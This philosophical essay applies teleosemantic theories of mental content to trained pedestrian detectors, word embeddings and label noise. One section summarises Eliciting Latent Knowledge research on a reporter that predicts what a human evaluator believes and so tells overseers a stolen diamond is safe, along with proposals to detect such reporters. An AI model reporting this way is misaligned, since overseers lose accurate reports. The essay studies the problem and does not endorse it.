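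The content of a representation is whatever it must map onto for its consumer to do its job in the Normal way. "Normal" is a technical term for how consumers of that kind did the job on the occasions that explain why they still exist. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, quotes the full definition from Millikan's 1984 book. A Normal explanation is the least detailed one that deduces a thing's success from its structure, the laws of nature, and conditions that held in as many of its past successes as possible. The explanation for a heart mentions the blood vessels and the electrical impulses that stimulate the muscle, but not where the impulses come from.

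Content is one part of these Normal conditions, and Kingsbury stresses that a Normal condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Suppose someone takes pity on a bright green chameleon sitting on a brown log and moves it onto the grass. The chameleon escapes its predators because its skin failed to match the log, but chameleons have not generally escaped that way. Likewise, a car might stop short of a child because its detector reported a litter bin as a pedestrian, and the report would be false even though the braking succeeded.

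Papineau defines content by the success of behaviour. If a consumer responds to *R* with behaviour *B*, whose purpose is to achieve an end *E*, then *R* represents the condition *C* that ensures that *B* achieves *E*. The end can be specific. A heart has done its job once it has pumped, even if damaged lungs supply no oxygen, and a desire for water has done its job once the water is in the body, even if drinking does the person no good. The braking controller's end is to stop the car short of people, whether or not this gets the passengers to work on time. In earlier writings, Papineau derived the contents of beliefs from those of desires and doubted that simpler creatures had states with determinate contents. A braking controller has no desires, so only his more general theory of 2016 covers it.

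Shea asks which relation between an internal state and the world explains a system's success at a task that evolution or learning has stabilised. His machine that moves along a line to a power source shows how this works. One internal state, *r*, varies with the machine's position, and another, *t*, with the position of the power source. The machine computes

δ = *t* − *r*

and sets its velocity according to δ. Now suppose that light falls on the bench from one end, so that *r* also varies with brightness. One could explain the machine's success by way of brightness, but only by adding that brightness varies with position. Shea calls the role of brightness in this explanation mediated. Position plays an unmediated role, because the explanation needs no further correlation, and so *r* represents position. In general, *R* represents *C* if *R* carries correlational information about *C* that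 plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task.

This test does not always give a single answer. The state *t* correlates equally well with the location of a power source and with the location of somewhere worth reaching, and the two correlations explain the machine's success equally directly. Shea accepts that nothing determines which of the two is the content.

### Frog food or a small dark thing

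The standard test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching mechanism uses that signal. The question is what the signal means.

On Neander's theory, the frog's signal means roughly "something small, dark and moving is there". Selection favoured frogs that responded to this combination of features because things with these features were often nutritious. But the frog's eye has no causal sensitivity to nutrition, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. On Millikan's theory, the signal means "frog food is there". The catching mechanism has the function of feeding the frog, and it succeeded in the past because food was there when the signal occurred. Papineau's definition leads to much the same content, since the presence of food is what makes a snap of the tongue achieve its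 end. Shea takes the signal to represent a nutritious flying object, because little black things explain the frog's success only through their tendency to be nutritious.

If an experimenter flicks a small pellet past the frog and the frog snaps, the signal is therefore true on Neander's theory and false on the others. Her theory still allows for some errors. The signal would misrepresent if something large and looming triggered it, and frogs with damage to the brain's thalamus do try to catch experimenters' hands and even their own limbs. But her theory counts far fewer of a healthy frog's wasted snaps as mistakes.

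Philosophers often settle such cases by intuition. *How Frogs See the World* calls this a dubious strategy and proposes asking instead which contents fit the best scientific explanations of what animals do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander and Peter Schulte both argue that this test counts against Millikan, because mainstream theories of vision hold that the visual system represents surface features first and properties such as edibility only afterwards. Engineers explain a detector's errors in a similar way. They would cite a mannequin's outline to explain why the detector reports it, but they would have to mention people to explain why anyone connected the detector to the brakes. The scientific test thus seems to favour Neander for the detector's inner workings, but it is much less decisive about the report that reaches the controller.

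### Four street scenes

We can compare the theories by applying them to a car whose controller has no map and brakes for any pedestrian that the detector reports straight ahead and within braking distance. Annotators labelled the training images by drawing boxes around real people wherever they appeared, and nearly all of those people were upright. The manufacturer kept the braking system because it stopped cars short of people.

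In each of four scenes, the detector reports a pedestrian and the car brakes. In the first, a workman carries a shop mannequin across the road. In the second, a poster at a bend, directly in front of the camera, shows a life-size pedestrian. In the third, at another bend, a customer stands behind a shop window, directly in front of the camera but off the car's route. In the fourth, a cyclist lies in the lane next to a fallen bicycle.

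| Theory | Content of the report | Mannequin | Poster | Person behind glass | Fallen cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | An upright, human-shaped body is at this place | Correct | Incorrect, though open to dispute | Correct | Incorrect |
| Millikan | A person is in the car's way at this place | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| Papineau | A person is at this place whom the car will hit unless it brakes | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
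| Shea | A person is at this place | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct | Unsettled |

A detector that reports a mannequin as a person raises the same question as a frog that snaps at a pellet. A camera cannot respond to whether a body is alive, so on Neander's theory the detector has no function of responding to that. Annotators may have left mannequins unboxed, and training would then have discouraged reports of them, but only where they looked different from people. For Millikan and Papineau, the report is false because braking has never done its job by sparing mannequins. On Shea's theory, the presence of people explains success in training directly, while the presence of human shapes explains it only given the further fact that human shapes usually belong to people.

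In the poster scene, the report is false on the three theories whose content mentions a person, because nobody is present. The result is less clear on Neander's theory. Her second clause favours bodies over the light they reflect, and a flat picture reflects the right light but is not a body. However, a detector that works from single images may be unable to respond differently to flat and solid figures. Someone could then argue that the content is only "a human outline is at this place", which would make the report correct.

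There is an upright human body behind the glass, so Neander counts that report as correct. Shea does too, because the annotators boxed people on pavements and behind windows as well as in the road, and whether someone was in a car's way made no difference to success in training. Millikan and Papineau count the report as false, because braking prevented collisions only when someone was in the way. But their verdict depends on the controller. If the controller had the car's route and itself computed who was in the way, it would need only people's locations from the detector. The content would then be "a person is at this place", and the same report would be correct.

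The fallen cyclist produces the most uncomfortable result for Neander's theory. Training favoured responses to upright bodies, so a response to one lying on the ground is like a frog's response to something large and looming. For Millikan, posture is not part of the content, because the least detailed explanation of how braking saved people does not include whether they were standing. Papineau's condition is also met, provided the car has room to stop. On Shea's theory, "person" and "upright person" explain the training results equally well because nearly everyone in the images was upright, so choosing between them requires more evidence than the training images provide.

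On Neander's theory, the report is correct when the car brakes for a mannequin and incorrect when it brakes for an injured cyclist. Her theory is about what sensory states represent, and it doesn't have to match what an engineer wants from a car. But a verifier who adopts it could prove that every report is correct and still show little about whether the car brakes for people.

### The kimu, the crow and the brakes

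Theories on which the user of an output fixes its content also have odd cases. In 1992 the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented the kimu, colour-blind creatures among whom a mutation produces a new brain state in response to red. Kimu with the mutation enjoy this state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation only because the climbers escape them.

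On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that a place is free of snorf. Pietroski finds this absurd. Modern kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. It seems much more natural to say that the state represents red, as Neander's theory implies.

Millikan accepts the consequence and replies that the property a state represents need not be the property that causes it. Otherwise no tortoise could represent its food as food, since nutritional value is invisible. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a desire to see red may be reason enough, and that scientists may not use contents to give animals good reasons.

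A perception module can have the same kind of history. Suppose a manufacturer fits cars with a module that responds to bright yellow, and the cars slow down whenever it reports something. Road workers wear yellow, so the cars drive into fewer trenches, which is why the manufacturer keeps the module. On a consumer theory, the reports mean "roadworks ahead", and a report on a yellow raincoat is false. This sounds less strange than the verdict on the kimu, perhaps because someone at the company knows about the trenches. If so, the example only weakly supports the consumer theory, since the company's purpose may be enough to explain the meaning without any history of use.

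Neander raised a different problem, that the contents may become too specific. A frog gains nothing from a fly that carries a deadly infection, or from any fly if a crow is standing nearby. Since the past successes all happened without infections or crows, the signal might have to mean "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Similarly, braking for a pedestrian may end badly if a lorry is close behind, so a pedestrian report might have to mean "a person is ahead and no lorry is close behind".

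Millikan answers that the signal could have such a content only if the producer had the function of making signals that map onto it. To have that function, the producer would have to be sensitive to something that carries the extra information. Nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries it, and nothing that reaches a forward-facing camera reveals a lorry behind the car. This reply works well for the lorry but less well for the infection, because if most flies are healthy, a small dark moving spot is a fair sign of healthy food in the same statistical way that it is a sign of food. The reply also makes content depend partly on the producer, and Millikan has rejected the common reading of her theory on which the consumer alone determines it.

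Background conditions cause a similar problem. The frog could not have benefited from its catch without oxygen and gravity, yet its signal is surely not about the oxygen level. Several interpreters reply on Millikan's behalf that content includes only conditions specific to the signal, which are not required, and do not Normally hold, when the signal is absent. By this rule, the content of a pedestrian report does not include working brakes and tyres, because the car has them whether or not there is a report.

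Papineau's definition is more vulnerable, because his condition has to *ensure* success. If a cyclist falls three metres in front of the car, braking will not prevent a collision. Read strictly, the definition makes the detector's report false, even though a person is lying exactly where the report places one. Papineau can avoid this result with his notion of specific functions. A detector isn't at fault when the car has no room to stop, just as a heart isn't at fault when the lungs fail. But then the definition has to set aside whatever other parts of the system must supply, so "ensures" alone no longer fixes the content. A verifier has to make the same distinction between what a report must get right and what the proof assumes about brakes, road and speed.

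### Properties a camera cannot respond to

Neander's theory avoids all three problems because it allows a sensory state to represent only properties that help cause it. This restriction also creates the theory's main difficulty, since controllers often need information about properties that can't affect a sensor.

A module might report that a pedestrian is about to step into the road. The future step cannot cause the report, so on Neander's theory the module could represent only what the camera responds to, such as a turned head or a foot at the kerb. If the pedestrian showed these cues but stayed put, the report would still be correct on this theory. But if a controller uses the report to slow the car in case the pedestrian steps out, it makes more sense to count the report as a wrong prediction, as a consumer theory allows.

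Millikan raised a general form of this objection, that no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow. Neander can fairly reply that her theory is about sensory states, and a thought about tomorrow isn't one. An engineer could give the same reply for a module with two separate parts, one to detect posture and one to predict movement from it. But many modules are a single network trained as a whole, with nothing to mark where sensing stops and prediction begins.

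Distance is more troublesome because it is an ordinary thing to perceive. Todd Ganson objected in 2021 that Neander's theory cannot account for representations of distance that rest on cues with only a statistical connection to it. A network that estimates distance from a single image can learn to use such cues. If, in its training images, people in front of shops were mostly farther away than people at the kerb, the network may use the shopfront as a cue, although the shopfront doesn't make anyone farther away. On Neander's theory, it is then doubtful that the network's output represents distance, however accurate it is. A braking proof may still assume that it does.

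### Several consumers, a new consumer or none

A frog's visual signal has had much the same use for a very long time, whereas engineers can connect a detector's output to several systems at once and change those connections quickly.

Suppose the same boxes go to the braking controller, to a planner that slows the car near busy pavements, and to a display that shows the driver where people are. The braking controller succeeds when the person is in the way, the planner when people are close to the road, and the display when a person is where the screen shows one. Millikan allows a representation to have more than one consumer, so one could look for a condition that all three need, such as "a person is at this place". Alternatively, each use could have its own content. This has the odd result that the report on the person behind glass is false for the brakes and true for the display, but it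 matches how a safety engineer would treat the report, as a needless stop in one system and no fault in the other.

In many cars, the boxes go to a tracker before they affect the brakes. The tracker is a program that links boxes from successive images into objects that persist over time. Papineau discusses a parallel case in human vision, where one mechanism detects edges and another uses its output to represent whole objects. The edge detector represents edges because the next mechanism treats its outputs in ways that suit edges. By the same reasoning, a detector that feeds a tracker represents that a person is at a certain place, and only a later stage represents that someone is in the way. Adding a tracker can therefore change what the detector's outputs mean without changing the detector's weights. It also means that the error behind braking at the shop window lies in whatever component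 determines who is in the car's way, rather than in the detector.

A manufacturer may also replace the controller through a software update after training. Suppose the new controller steers around any human-sized obstacle, alive or not. The old controller's successes involved people, and the new controller has no successes yet. As with the mannequin counter, historical theories disagree about whether the output's content changes at once or only after the new controller has had some successes.

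*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for changing it at once. For AI systems, the paper proposes replacing etiological (historical) functions with deployment functions. A system's deployment function is to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, regardless of what it was trained on. A component has the function of doing *F* if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing *F*, even if nobody knows that it does. The paper compares this with Roman concrete, which resists seawater because its minerals form plate-like structures that stop cracks from spreading. The Romans didn't know this, but forming those structures was still the minerals' function, because it served the purpose for which the Romans used the concrete.

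This gives a clear answer for the replaced controller. If the new system's job is to avoid obstacles of human size, a report on a mannequin is correct from the day of the update. The paper also reasonably observes that researchers who study the inside of a network usually want to explain how well it does its present job. Its definition of a component's function is less satisfactory. Read literally, it implies that a component that never does *F* does not have *F* as its function, so it has the same trouble with broken parts as Cummins's definition. The paper avoids this by referring to a component's "characteristic" contribution, but that term then needs defining. An obvious option is to define it by past performance, which would bring back some of the history that the account was meant to replace.

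Some detectors have no controller. Researchers train them, score them on a benchmark and publish the result. The scoring program receives the boxes, but it is not a consumer in Millikan's sense, because its job is to count errors and it can do that equally well when every report is wrong. A braking controller, by contrast, does its job in the Normal way only if the reports correspond to people. Millikan would have to look elsewhere for a consumer, perhaps to the researchers themselves. Neander's theory needs no consumer and assigns the same content as before. Shea's theory also applies, because feedback stabilised the detector's behaviour during training. Shea does not require an internal state to correlate with anything before the system learns to use it, and he mentions artificial neural networks as a case in which the correlations and the behaviour develop together.

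A consumer theorist can also look for consumers inside the network. Mallory (2026), in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based theory to one algorithm for producing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Umeå University's announcement of Mallory's earlier talk on the subject names Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013, as the test case. Word2Vec trains a small network to predict which words occur near each other, and the embeddings are weights that the network learns during this training. They seem to track word meanings, but nobody can read a meaning directly off the numbers.

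Mallory concludes that an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. The embedding for "dog" would then carry facts about the words that occur around "dog" rather than about dogs. Mallory also argues that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe how things are and direct what happens next. A beaver's tail slap, for example, both indicates danger and makes other beavers dive. The embeddings also meet Millikan's requirement for a mapping rule, because a change from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in what they represent. Mallory separates the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features, much as one might separate what a detector's box represents from what the box's height represents.

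On this analysis, the features of a detector that exists only for a benchmark have consumers even though its bounding boxes control nothing, because later layers use the features that earlier layers produce. During training, those later layers succeeded when their boxes matched the annotators' boxes. If an embedding is about the text around a word, the detector's features may be about labelled regions of images, in which case they are about people in the street only as far as the labels are.

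## Whether the objective, the labels or the designers decide

A detector's reports can be judged by the training objective, the labelling guidelines or the designers' purpose. For most images the same report meets all three standards, but they can conflict. An annotator can mislabel what is in the street, and a guideline can exclude someone the designers would want the car to detect. Anyone who bases content on selection has to specify which standard applies in such cases.

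Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a program, SmartCredit, that rates loan applicants as high or low risk. A programmer, Pat, labels thousands of past borrowers to train it and mistakenly marks three reliable ones, A, B and C, as high risk. The program's high-risk rating could then mean either "high risk" or "high risk, or one of A, B and C". Pat's mistakes become part of the meaning if the rating means whatever property the examples with that label share, but not if it means the property Pat intended to mark. Pat also invents some borrowers to fill gaps in the records. There is no fact about whether an invented borrower is high risk, so those labels record only what Pat thinks.

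### Where the pedestrian appears in the loss

The mathematics of training is easiest to follow for a single place in the image. Let *x* be the image, and let *s* be 1 if a pedestrian is really at that place and 0 if not. Let *y* be 1 if the label file has a box there and 0 if not, and let *f*(*x*) be the network's score. Training looks for weights that make the expected loss small:

*L* = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

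Here ℓ is the penalty for giving the score *f*(*x*) when the label is *y*, and E is the average over images and their labels. The true state *s* is not an input to ℓ. It comes in only when we ask how likely an image is to get a certain label:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σₛ P(*y* | *x*, *s*) P(*s* | *x*)

The pedestrian therefore affects the loss only through the label. Suppose two cities supply identical images and labels. In one city every boxed figure is a person, and in the other a few are waxworks that fooled the annotators. Any given set of weights has the same loss on both datasets, so the same training run would produce the same detector.

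For a common penalty, the log loss, we can also work out what an ideal network would learn. The penalty is −log *f* when the label is 1 and −log(1 − *f*) when it is 0. If *q* is the probability that an image like this one gets a box, the expected penalty is −*q* log *f* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *f*), which is smallest when *f* = *q*. The ideal score is thus the probability that an annotator would draw a box. Let *p* be the probability that a pedestrian is there, *m* the chance that an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in such an image, and *a* the chance that an annotator boxes something else. Then

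*f*(*x*) = (1 − *m*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)

Random labelling mistakes largely cancel out in training, but a network can learn systematic ones. If annotators overlook one pedestrian in twenty at random and never box anything else, a clearly visible pedestrian gets a score of 0.95, well above a threshold of 0.5. If they instead overlook nine in ten wheelchair users and nobody else, a clearly visible wheelchair user gets a score of 0.1, and the detector doesn't report them. Yet if one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, the second set of labels omits fewer than 0.1% of pedestrians, against 5% for the first. A real network might still find some wheelchair users because they resemble other people.

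The choice of penalty matters as well. Cappelen and Dever compare the log loss with the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the score and the label. An ideal network would learn the same thing from either, but a real one makes errors, and the penalties treat large errors differently. If the program gives a high-risk applicant a 0.001 chance of being high risk instead of 0.01, the log loss rises by half and the Brier score by less than 2%. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit often makes such extreme errors about bitcoin speculators. The simplest property that fits its outputs could then be "high risk" under one penalty and "a bitcoin speculator, or anyone else who is high risk" under the other. Nothing in the training run determines which penalty is the right one for fixing meaning. They propose choosing the interpretation that gives the system's users the most knowledge,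 which moves the decision outside the training run.

### "An annotator would mark this as a pedestrian"

Under the expected loss, training kept weights because their outputs agreed with the labels. Whenever an annotator's judgement differed from what was in the street, training favoured agreement with the annotator. If a state means what it was selected to correspond to, a detector's report means "an annotator would mark this as a pedestrian". On this label-prediction reading, a report of a pedestrian is true even if the object is a waxwork, provided it would fool most annotators.

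Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article from a website about mathematics and AI safety, illustrates the difficulty with an example. One person puts a strawberry on a pedestal, and another sees it, classifies it and presses a button that labels the example as positive. The programmers want the system to learn about the strawberry, but they can indicate it only through the second person's classification, and a system could learn to predict that classification instead.

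Shea's theory also seems to support the label-prediction reading. In the street scenes above, the report had the content "a person is at this place" under his theory, assuming that success in training meant putting boxes around people. If success only means matching the label file, an annotator's readiness to draw a box explains that success directly. The presence of a person explains it only because annotators box people, and Shea's test excludes such indirect explanations.

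Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study a similar contrast in AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, they imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and is trained on answers that people gave after watching the video. This training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" translates the system's own model of the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

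If the people who supply the training answers are always right, both reporters have the same loss, and nobody knows which one training would find. If those people ever make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets a lower loss. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about this problem using diagrams in which arrows show what depends on what. In these diagrams, no arrow runs directly from a fact the evaluator cannot observe to the training reward. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes of a learnable kind during training, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. It also proves that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, a training method that doesn't discriminate between equally capable systems may still produce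 a simulator. This second result doesn't quantify the risk.

The contrast applies only partly to a pedestrian detector, because it assumes a system with knowledge that it may or may not report. A simple detector that gets the same image as the annotator has no such knowledge. But Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams both camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) to a person who cannot interpret the lidar. The same situation could arise with a car. If annotators work from camera images and the detector also receives lidar, the lidar may reveal a pedestrian whom glare hides from the camera. The annotators draw no box, so training penalizes the detector for reporting that person. With enough such examples, the detector could learn to ignore the lidar whenever a human would have seen no pedestrian.

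Several proposals try to prevent this. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, training a second system to point out how the person might be mistaken, and finding the few examples that most favour the simulator so that people can recheck them. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, reporting on a later competition, describes attempts to recognise a human simulator from its internal activations, because a reporter that simulates people should contain information that helps another model predict their behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model with oversight of varying quality, so that in use it can draw on what it has learned about an ideal evaluator. For a detector, engineers could mark each label with the care that went into it, from one hurried annotator to an on-site check, and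 then ask the detector for the most careful kind of label. An annotator who never made mistakes would mark every pedestrian and nothing else, so in that ideal case the label-prediction reading and the ordinary reading would have the same correctness condition.

These results concern what a trained system will do, and a further argument is needed to establish what its outputs mean. Friedl and colleagues assume that each question refers unambiguously to a fact in the world. They count the simulator's answer that the diamond is safe as a dishonest answer about the diamond, but on the label-prediction reading it would be a true answer about what people believe. The theorems can't support that reading because they take the meaning of the answer as given. They do show that a detector's behaviour could fit the label-prediction reading perfectly while failing to do what its designers wanted.

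### Whose selection makes the label a means

One reply is that matching labels was only a means of detecting people. Under Neander's clause about means, the detector's report would then be about the pedestrian rather than the label, just as a frog's signal is about the moving thing rather than the light.

Whether this works depends on what did the selecting. For the frog, evolution selected both the means and the end. A frog that snapped at patterns of light with no food behind them went hungry, so food itself affected which frogs reproduced. The training program has no comparable connection with pedestrians, because it favours matching the labels whether or not the labels mark people. If someone replaced the pedestrian labels with boxes around letterboxes halfway through a run, the program would carry on lowering the loss and produce a letterbox detector.

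The designers did the selecting. They chose street scenes, wrote guidelines and paid annotators because they expected the boxes to go around people, and they would have stopped the run if they had discovered the letterboxes. The reply therefore depends on the designers' selection. Anyone who thinks training gives a detector its function regardless of what people intended can't use this reply, and has to accept something close to the label-prediction reading.

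Efforts to correct labels illustrate this selection. The best-studied case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers used throughout the 2010s to train and compare image classifiers. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for its 50,000 validation images. They used networks to generate candidate categories, which people then judged, and an image could have more than one correct label. Recent networks had improved much less when scored on the new labels than on the original ones. The best networks also agreed with the new labels more closely than the original labels did.

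Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten datasets and asked crowd workers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average across the datasets, and 6% in ImageNet's validation set. On images whose labels they had corrected, smaller networks sometimes beat larger ones. Vasudevan and colleagues, in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), reviewed by hand every supposed mistake that a few leading classifiers made on a version of ImageNet that allows several labels per image, and found that nearly half were not mistakes.

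Beyer's finding that the networks did better than the labels they had learned from is consistent with the label-prediction reading. The formula for the ideal score predicts this finding, because a network that learns what annotators *usually* choose will disagree with an annotator's occasional slip. The result for small and large networks also fits the reading well, because a larger network can learn more of the pattern in people's errors. We therefore can't tell from the networks' behaviour whether the reading is correct.

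The fact that people corrected the labels counts against the label-prediction reading. They compared the labels with the photographs and changed the labels that did not match. If labels were the final standard, no label could be wrong. But corrections are a limited guide to content. When reviewers disagree about whether a picture shows dough or a bagel, the people who commissioned the dataset may never have had a view, in which case their purpose does not settle the question.

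The label-prediction reading also has trouble explaining why it stops at the annotator. Suppose a software fault shifts every box ten pixels to the left when it saves the annotators' work. The loss compares the network's output with the saved file, so the network learns to place its boxes ten pixels too far left. The reasoning that made the output about the annotator's judgement rather than the pedestrian would now make it about the file, and every shifted box would be correct. Most people would instead call the file corrupt, because it fails to record what the annotators judged. But annotators can also fail to record what was in the street, and it is hard to see why only the first failure should count as corruption. Calling either one a failure relies on what people wanted the file for.

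On a consumer theory, the label-prediction reading fails for a simpler reason once the detector is in a car. Braking saved people because people were there, whether or not any annotator would have marked them. The reading is most plausible for a detector that exists only for a benchmark, where people have used its outputs only to check agreement with labels.

### When the standards conflict

Three examples show how the standards can disagree about a report that a detector makes. The first is the shifted box. In the second, the guidelines exclude posters, but annotators working quickly have regularly boxed the life-size figures on bus shelters, and the detector reports one of them. In the third, the guidelines exclude people in vehicles, and the detector reports someone sitting in the open boot of a parked car with their legs in the road.

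| Report | Agrees with the label file? | Agrees with the guidelines? | Serves the designers' purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box shifted by a software fault | Yes | No | No |
| Figure on a bus shelter | Yes | No | No |
| Person in the open boot of a car | No | No | Yes |

The bus-shelter figures are like Pat's three borrowers, except that the mistake is systematic and so easier for the network to learn. "The labels" here could mean the boxes annotators were supposed to draw or the boxes they did draw. Training used only the boxes they drew. Anyone who says that the report is false must therefore appeal to the guidelines, which get their authority from the designers who issued them.

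It makes sense to exclude people in vehicles, because a car already has to avoid other vehicles, whoever is inside them, and a pedestrian box on every visible driver would clutter the controller's input. Here the guidelines express the designers' purpose more precisely than the word "pedestrian" does, and a report on a driver behind a windscreen is wrong by all three standards. The person in the open boot is different because excluding them doesn't serve the rule's purpose. The designers' purpose supports counting the report as correct if they would amend the rule on seeing this case, but not if they would keep it and have another module handle such people. Sometimes nobody has considered the case, and then the content has no settled boundary until somebody decides.

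The designers' purpose can be broad or narrow. They want a car that doesn't hit people, and they want a module that reports pedestrians so that the car can avoid them. Only the narrower purpose gives the detector a job distinct from that of the brakes. Cappelen and Dever list several possible sources for the purpose that fixes an AI system's content: the designers' intentions, whatever would count as the system's own survival, or the goals of the people and the system taken together. For a detector, the nearest thing to survival is staying in service. That depends on what happens on the road, so by this standard pedestrians would matter directly and not only through labels. But a firm might also keep a detector because it is cheap, and that wouldn't make the detector's reports about money.

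A pretrained network raises a different conflict. Suppose engineers take a network trained on ImageNet, freeze its early layers and train only the last few on street scenes with pedestrian labels. The output's meaning is clear, because the new labels and the designers' purpose both concern pedestrians. The network's earlier success at telling dog breeds apart has no bearing on what a pedestrian report means. The frozen layers are harder to interpret, because the pedestrian labels never changed their weights. They are connected to pedestrians only because engineers chose this network and the new layers learned to use its features. On a producer theory, a frozen feature arguably keeps the function that ImageNet training gave it, while on a consumer theory it has acquired a new one.

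Systematic errors in ImageNet's labels may have shaped the frozen features, and an auditor who checks only the street labels won't find those errors. The auditor could confirm that the pedestrian labels used to train the output were faultless and still not know why the network confuses two kinds of object.

### Whether the account only restates the specification

The natural way to settle most of these conflicts was to ask what the designers wanted. One could therefore object that teleosemantics adds nothing when applied to artefacts. If a detector's reports mean "pedestrian" because the specification calls for pedestrians, an engineer can read the specification and doesn't need a theory of content.

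Philosophers usually put the point in terms of intentionality, the property of being about something. A written sentence has derived intentionality: it is about something only because people use and understand it in a certain way. Original intentionality, which many philosophers attribute to thoughts, doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a broad agreement that a state has underived meaning only if it has both a causal or informational relation to what it is about and a history of selection or learning. Teleosemantics was meant to explain underived meaning. If a detector has only derived meaning, the way its designers use and understand it seems to explain that meaning without teleosemantics.

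Dennett rejects the contrast between people and artefacts because he regards people as artefacts too, built by natural selection as survival machines for genes. On his view, our thoughts also get their meaning from what our parts are for, so no meaning is original in the sense the objection requires. If he is right, a theory that works for brains should also work for coin testers and detectors.

Even if both kinds of meaning are derived, Dennett's comparison makes it easy to overlook a difference in their origins. The designers of a detector already had the concept of a pedestrian and could write it into a specification, which we can consult, before the module existed. Natural selection had no concept of a fly to pass on to frogs. A theory of the frog's signal therefore has to explain how content arises from something that has none, whereas a theory of the detector can begin with the content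 of the designers' plans.

Frances Egan is sceptical about selected functions even where there is no designer. *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* (Egan 2022) argues that they are not needed in theories of how the brain computes. Such a theory proposes that part of the brain computes a certain mathematical function and explains why computing it helps the creature in its normal surroundings. For example, one theory of early vision holds that the visual system calculates how sharply brightness changes across an image, which helps because sharp changes often mark the edges of objects. That explanation does not depend on the system's evolutionary history.

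Egan also explains error without appealing to history. An interpretation of an adding device assigns numbers to its physical states. If the states for 57 and 43 lead to the state for 100, the device has added correctly. If they lead to the state for 99, it has made a mistake. If damage puts it into a state to which the interpretation assigns no number, it has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. In Egan's wider view, everyday contents such as "edge" or "fly" are a gloss that theorists add to show how the mathematics bears on the task they want to explain.

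This account works less well for a trained detector. We can state the adder's standard, addition, without examining the device, but the only exact statement of the mathematical function a detector computes is the network itself, with all its weights. When a bus-shelter poster triggers a report, the chip has computed that function correctly. By Egan's standard, a chip that corrupts a number in memory has made an error, but one that reports the poster has not. We can call that report an error only if we add the gloss "pedestrian". For an engineered system, the obvious source of that gloss is the specification, so Egan's view supports the objection.

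One could go further and do without content. In a dialogue by Cappelen and Dever, a sceptic called Alfred is developing a self-driving car and has written a program that beeps when a pedestrian is in the road. He cares only that the car doesn't hit anyone, and he sees no reason to ask whether the beep means anything. That attitude is reasonable for someone who can test the whole car, but a verifier who wants to prove something about the controller separately needs a premise about what the beep corresponds to.

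A milder proposal is to treat a detector's output purely as evidence. Cappelen and Dever reply with the example of a stop-sign detector. The network responds to some enormously complicated property of pixel arrays, and small alterations to a picture, such as a few pieces of coloured tape, can change whether it has that property without changing whether it shows a stop sign. They argue that the network's success on the training examples therefore gives us little reason to treat its output as reliable evidence of stop signs elsewhere. This seems too strong, since tests on new images do provide evidence about similar images. But they are right that someone has to say what the output is supposed to be evidence of before anyone can measure its reliability. They also suspect that a full theory of such evidence would be close to a theory of content.

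The objection is largely correct about the final output of a well-specified module. A verifier who wants to know what a pedestrian report is supposed to mean should read the specification and the labelling guidelines, and philosophers can add little except to explain why those documents have authority. The objection is much weaker when applied to what happens inside the network.

Nobody specifies a network's internal features, so a module's specification can't settle what they represent. Suppose researchers find a feature that responds strongly to people's legs and sometimes to the legs of café tables. It might represent legs of either kind, or it might represent people's legs and sometimes respond to table legs by mistake. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that researchers who look only for correlations will tend to conclude that such a feature has several meanings,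 when it may have one meaning and sometimes be wrong. A teleosemanticist would look at what training favoured. If responding to people's legs lowered the loss and responding to table legs raised it, training kept the feature despite its responses to tables, and those responses are errors. Engineers could investigate this by checking how the training images that contain tables changed the weights.

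Training can produce orderly structures that no one asked for. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* reports an experiment by Abdou and colleagues (2021) on language models that had learned only from text. The models' activations for colour words partly mirrored the similarities between the colours as people see them. The paper cautions that this match alone does not show that the models represent colours. The match could be a coincidence, or the activations could mirror some other structure that happens to resemble that of the colours, such as patterns in how people use the words. Whether the models represent colours depends on whether they use the match and whether this explains their success. Similarly, a detector's feature that rises and falls with a pedestrian's height in metres might be useful because it tracks the height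 of the box in pixels. The designers' documents could not settle which of the two heights the feature represents.

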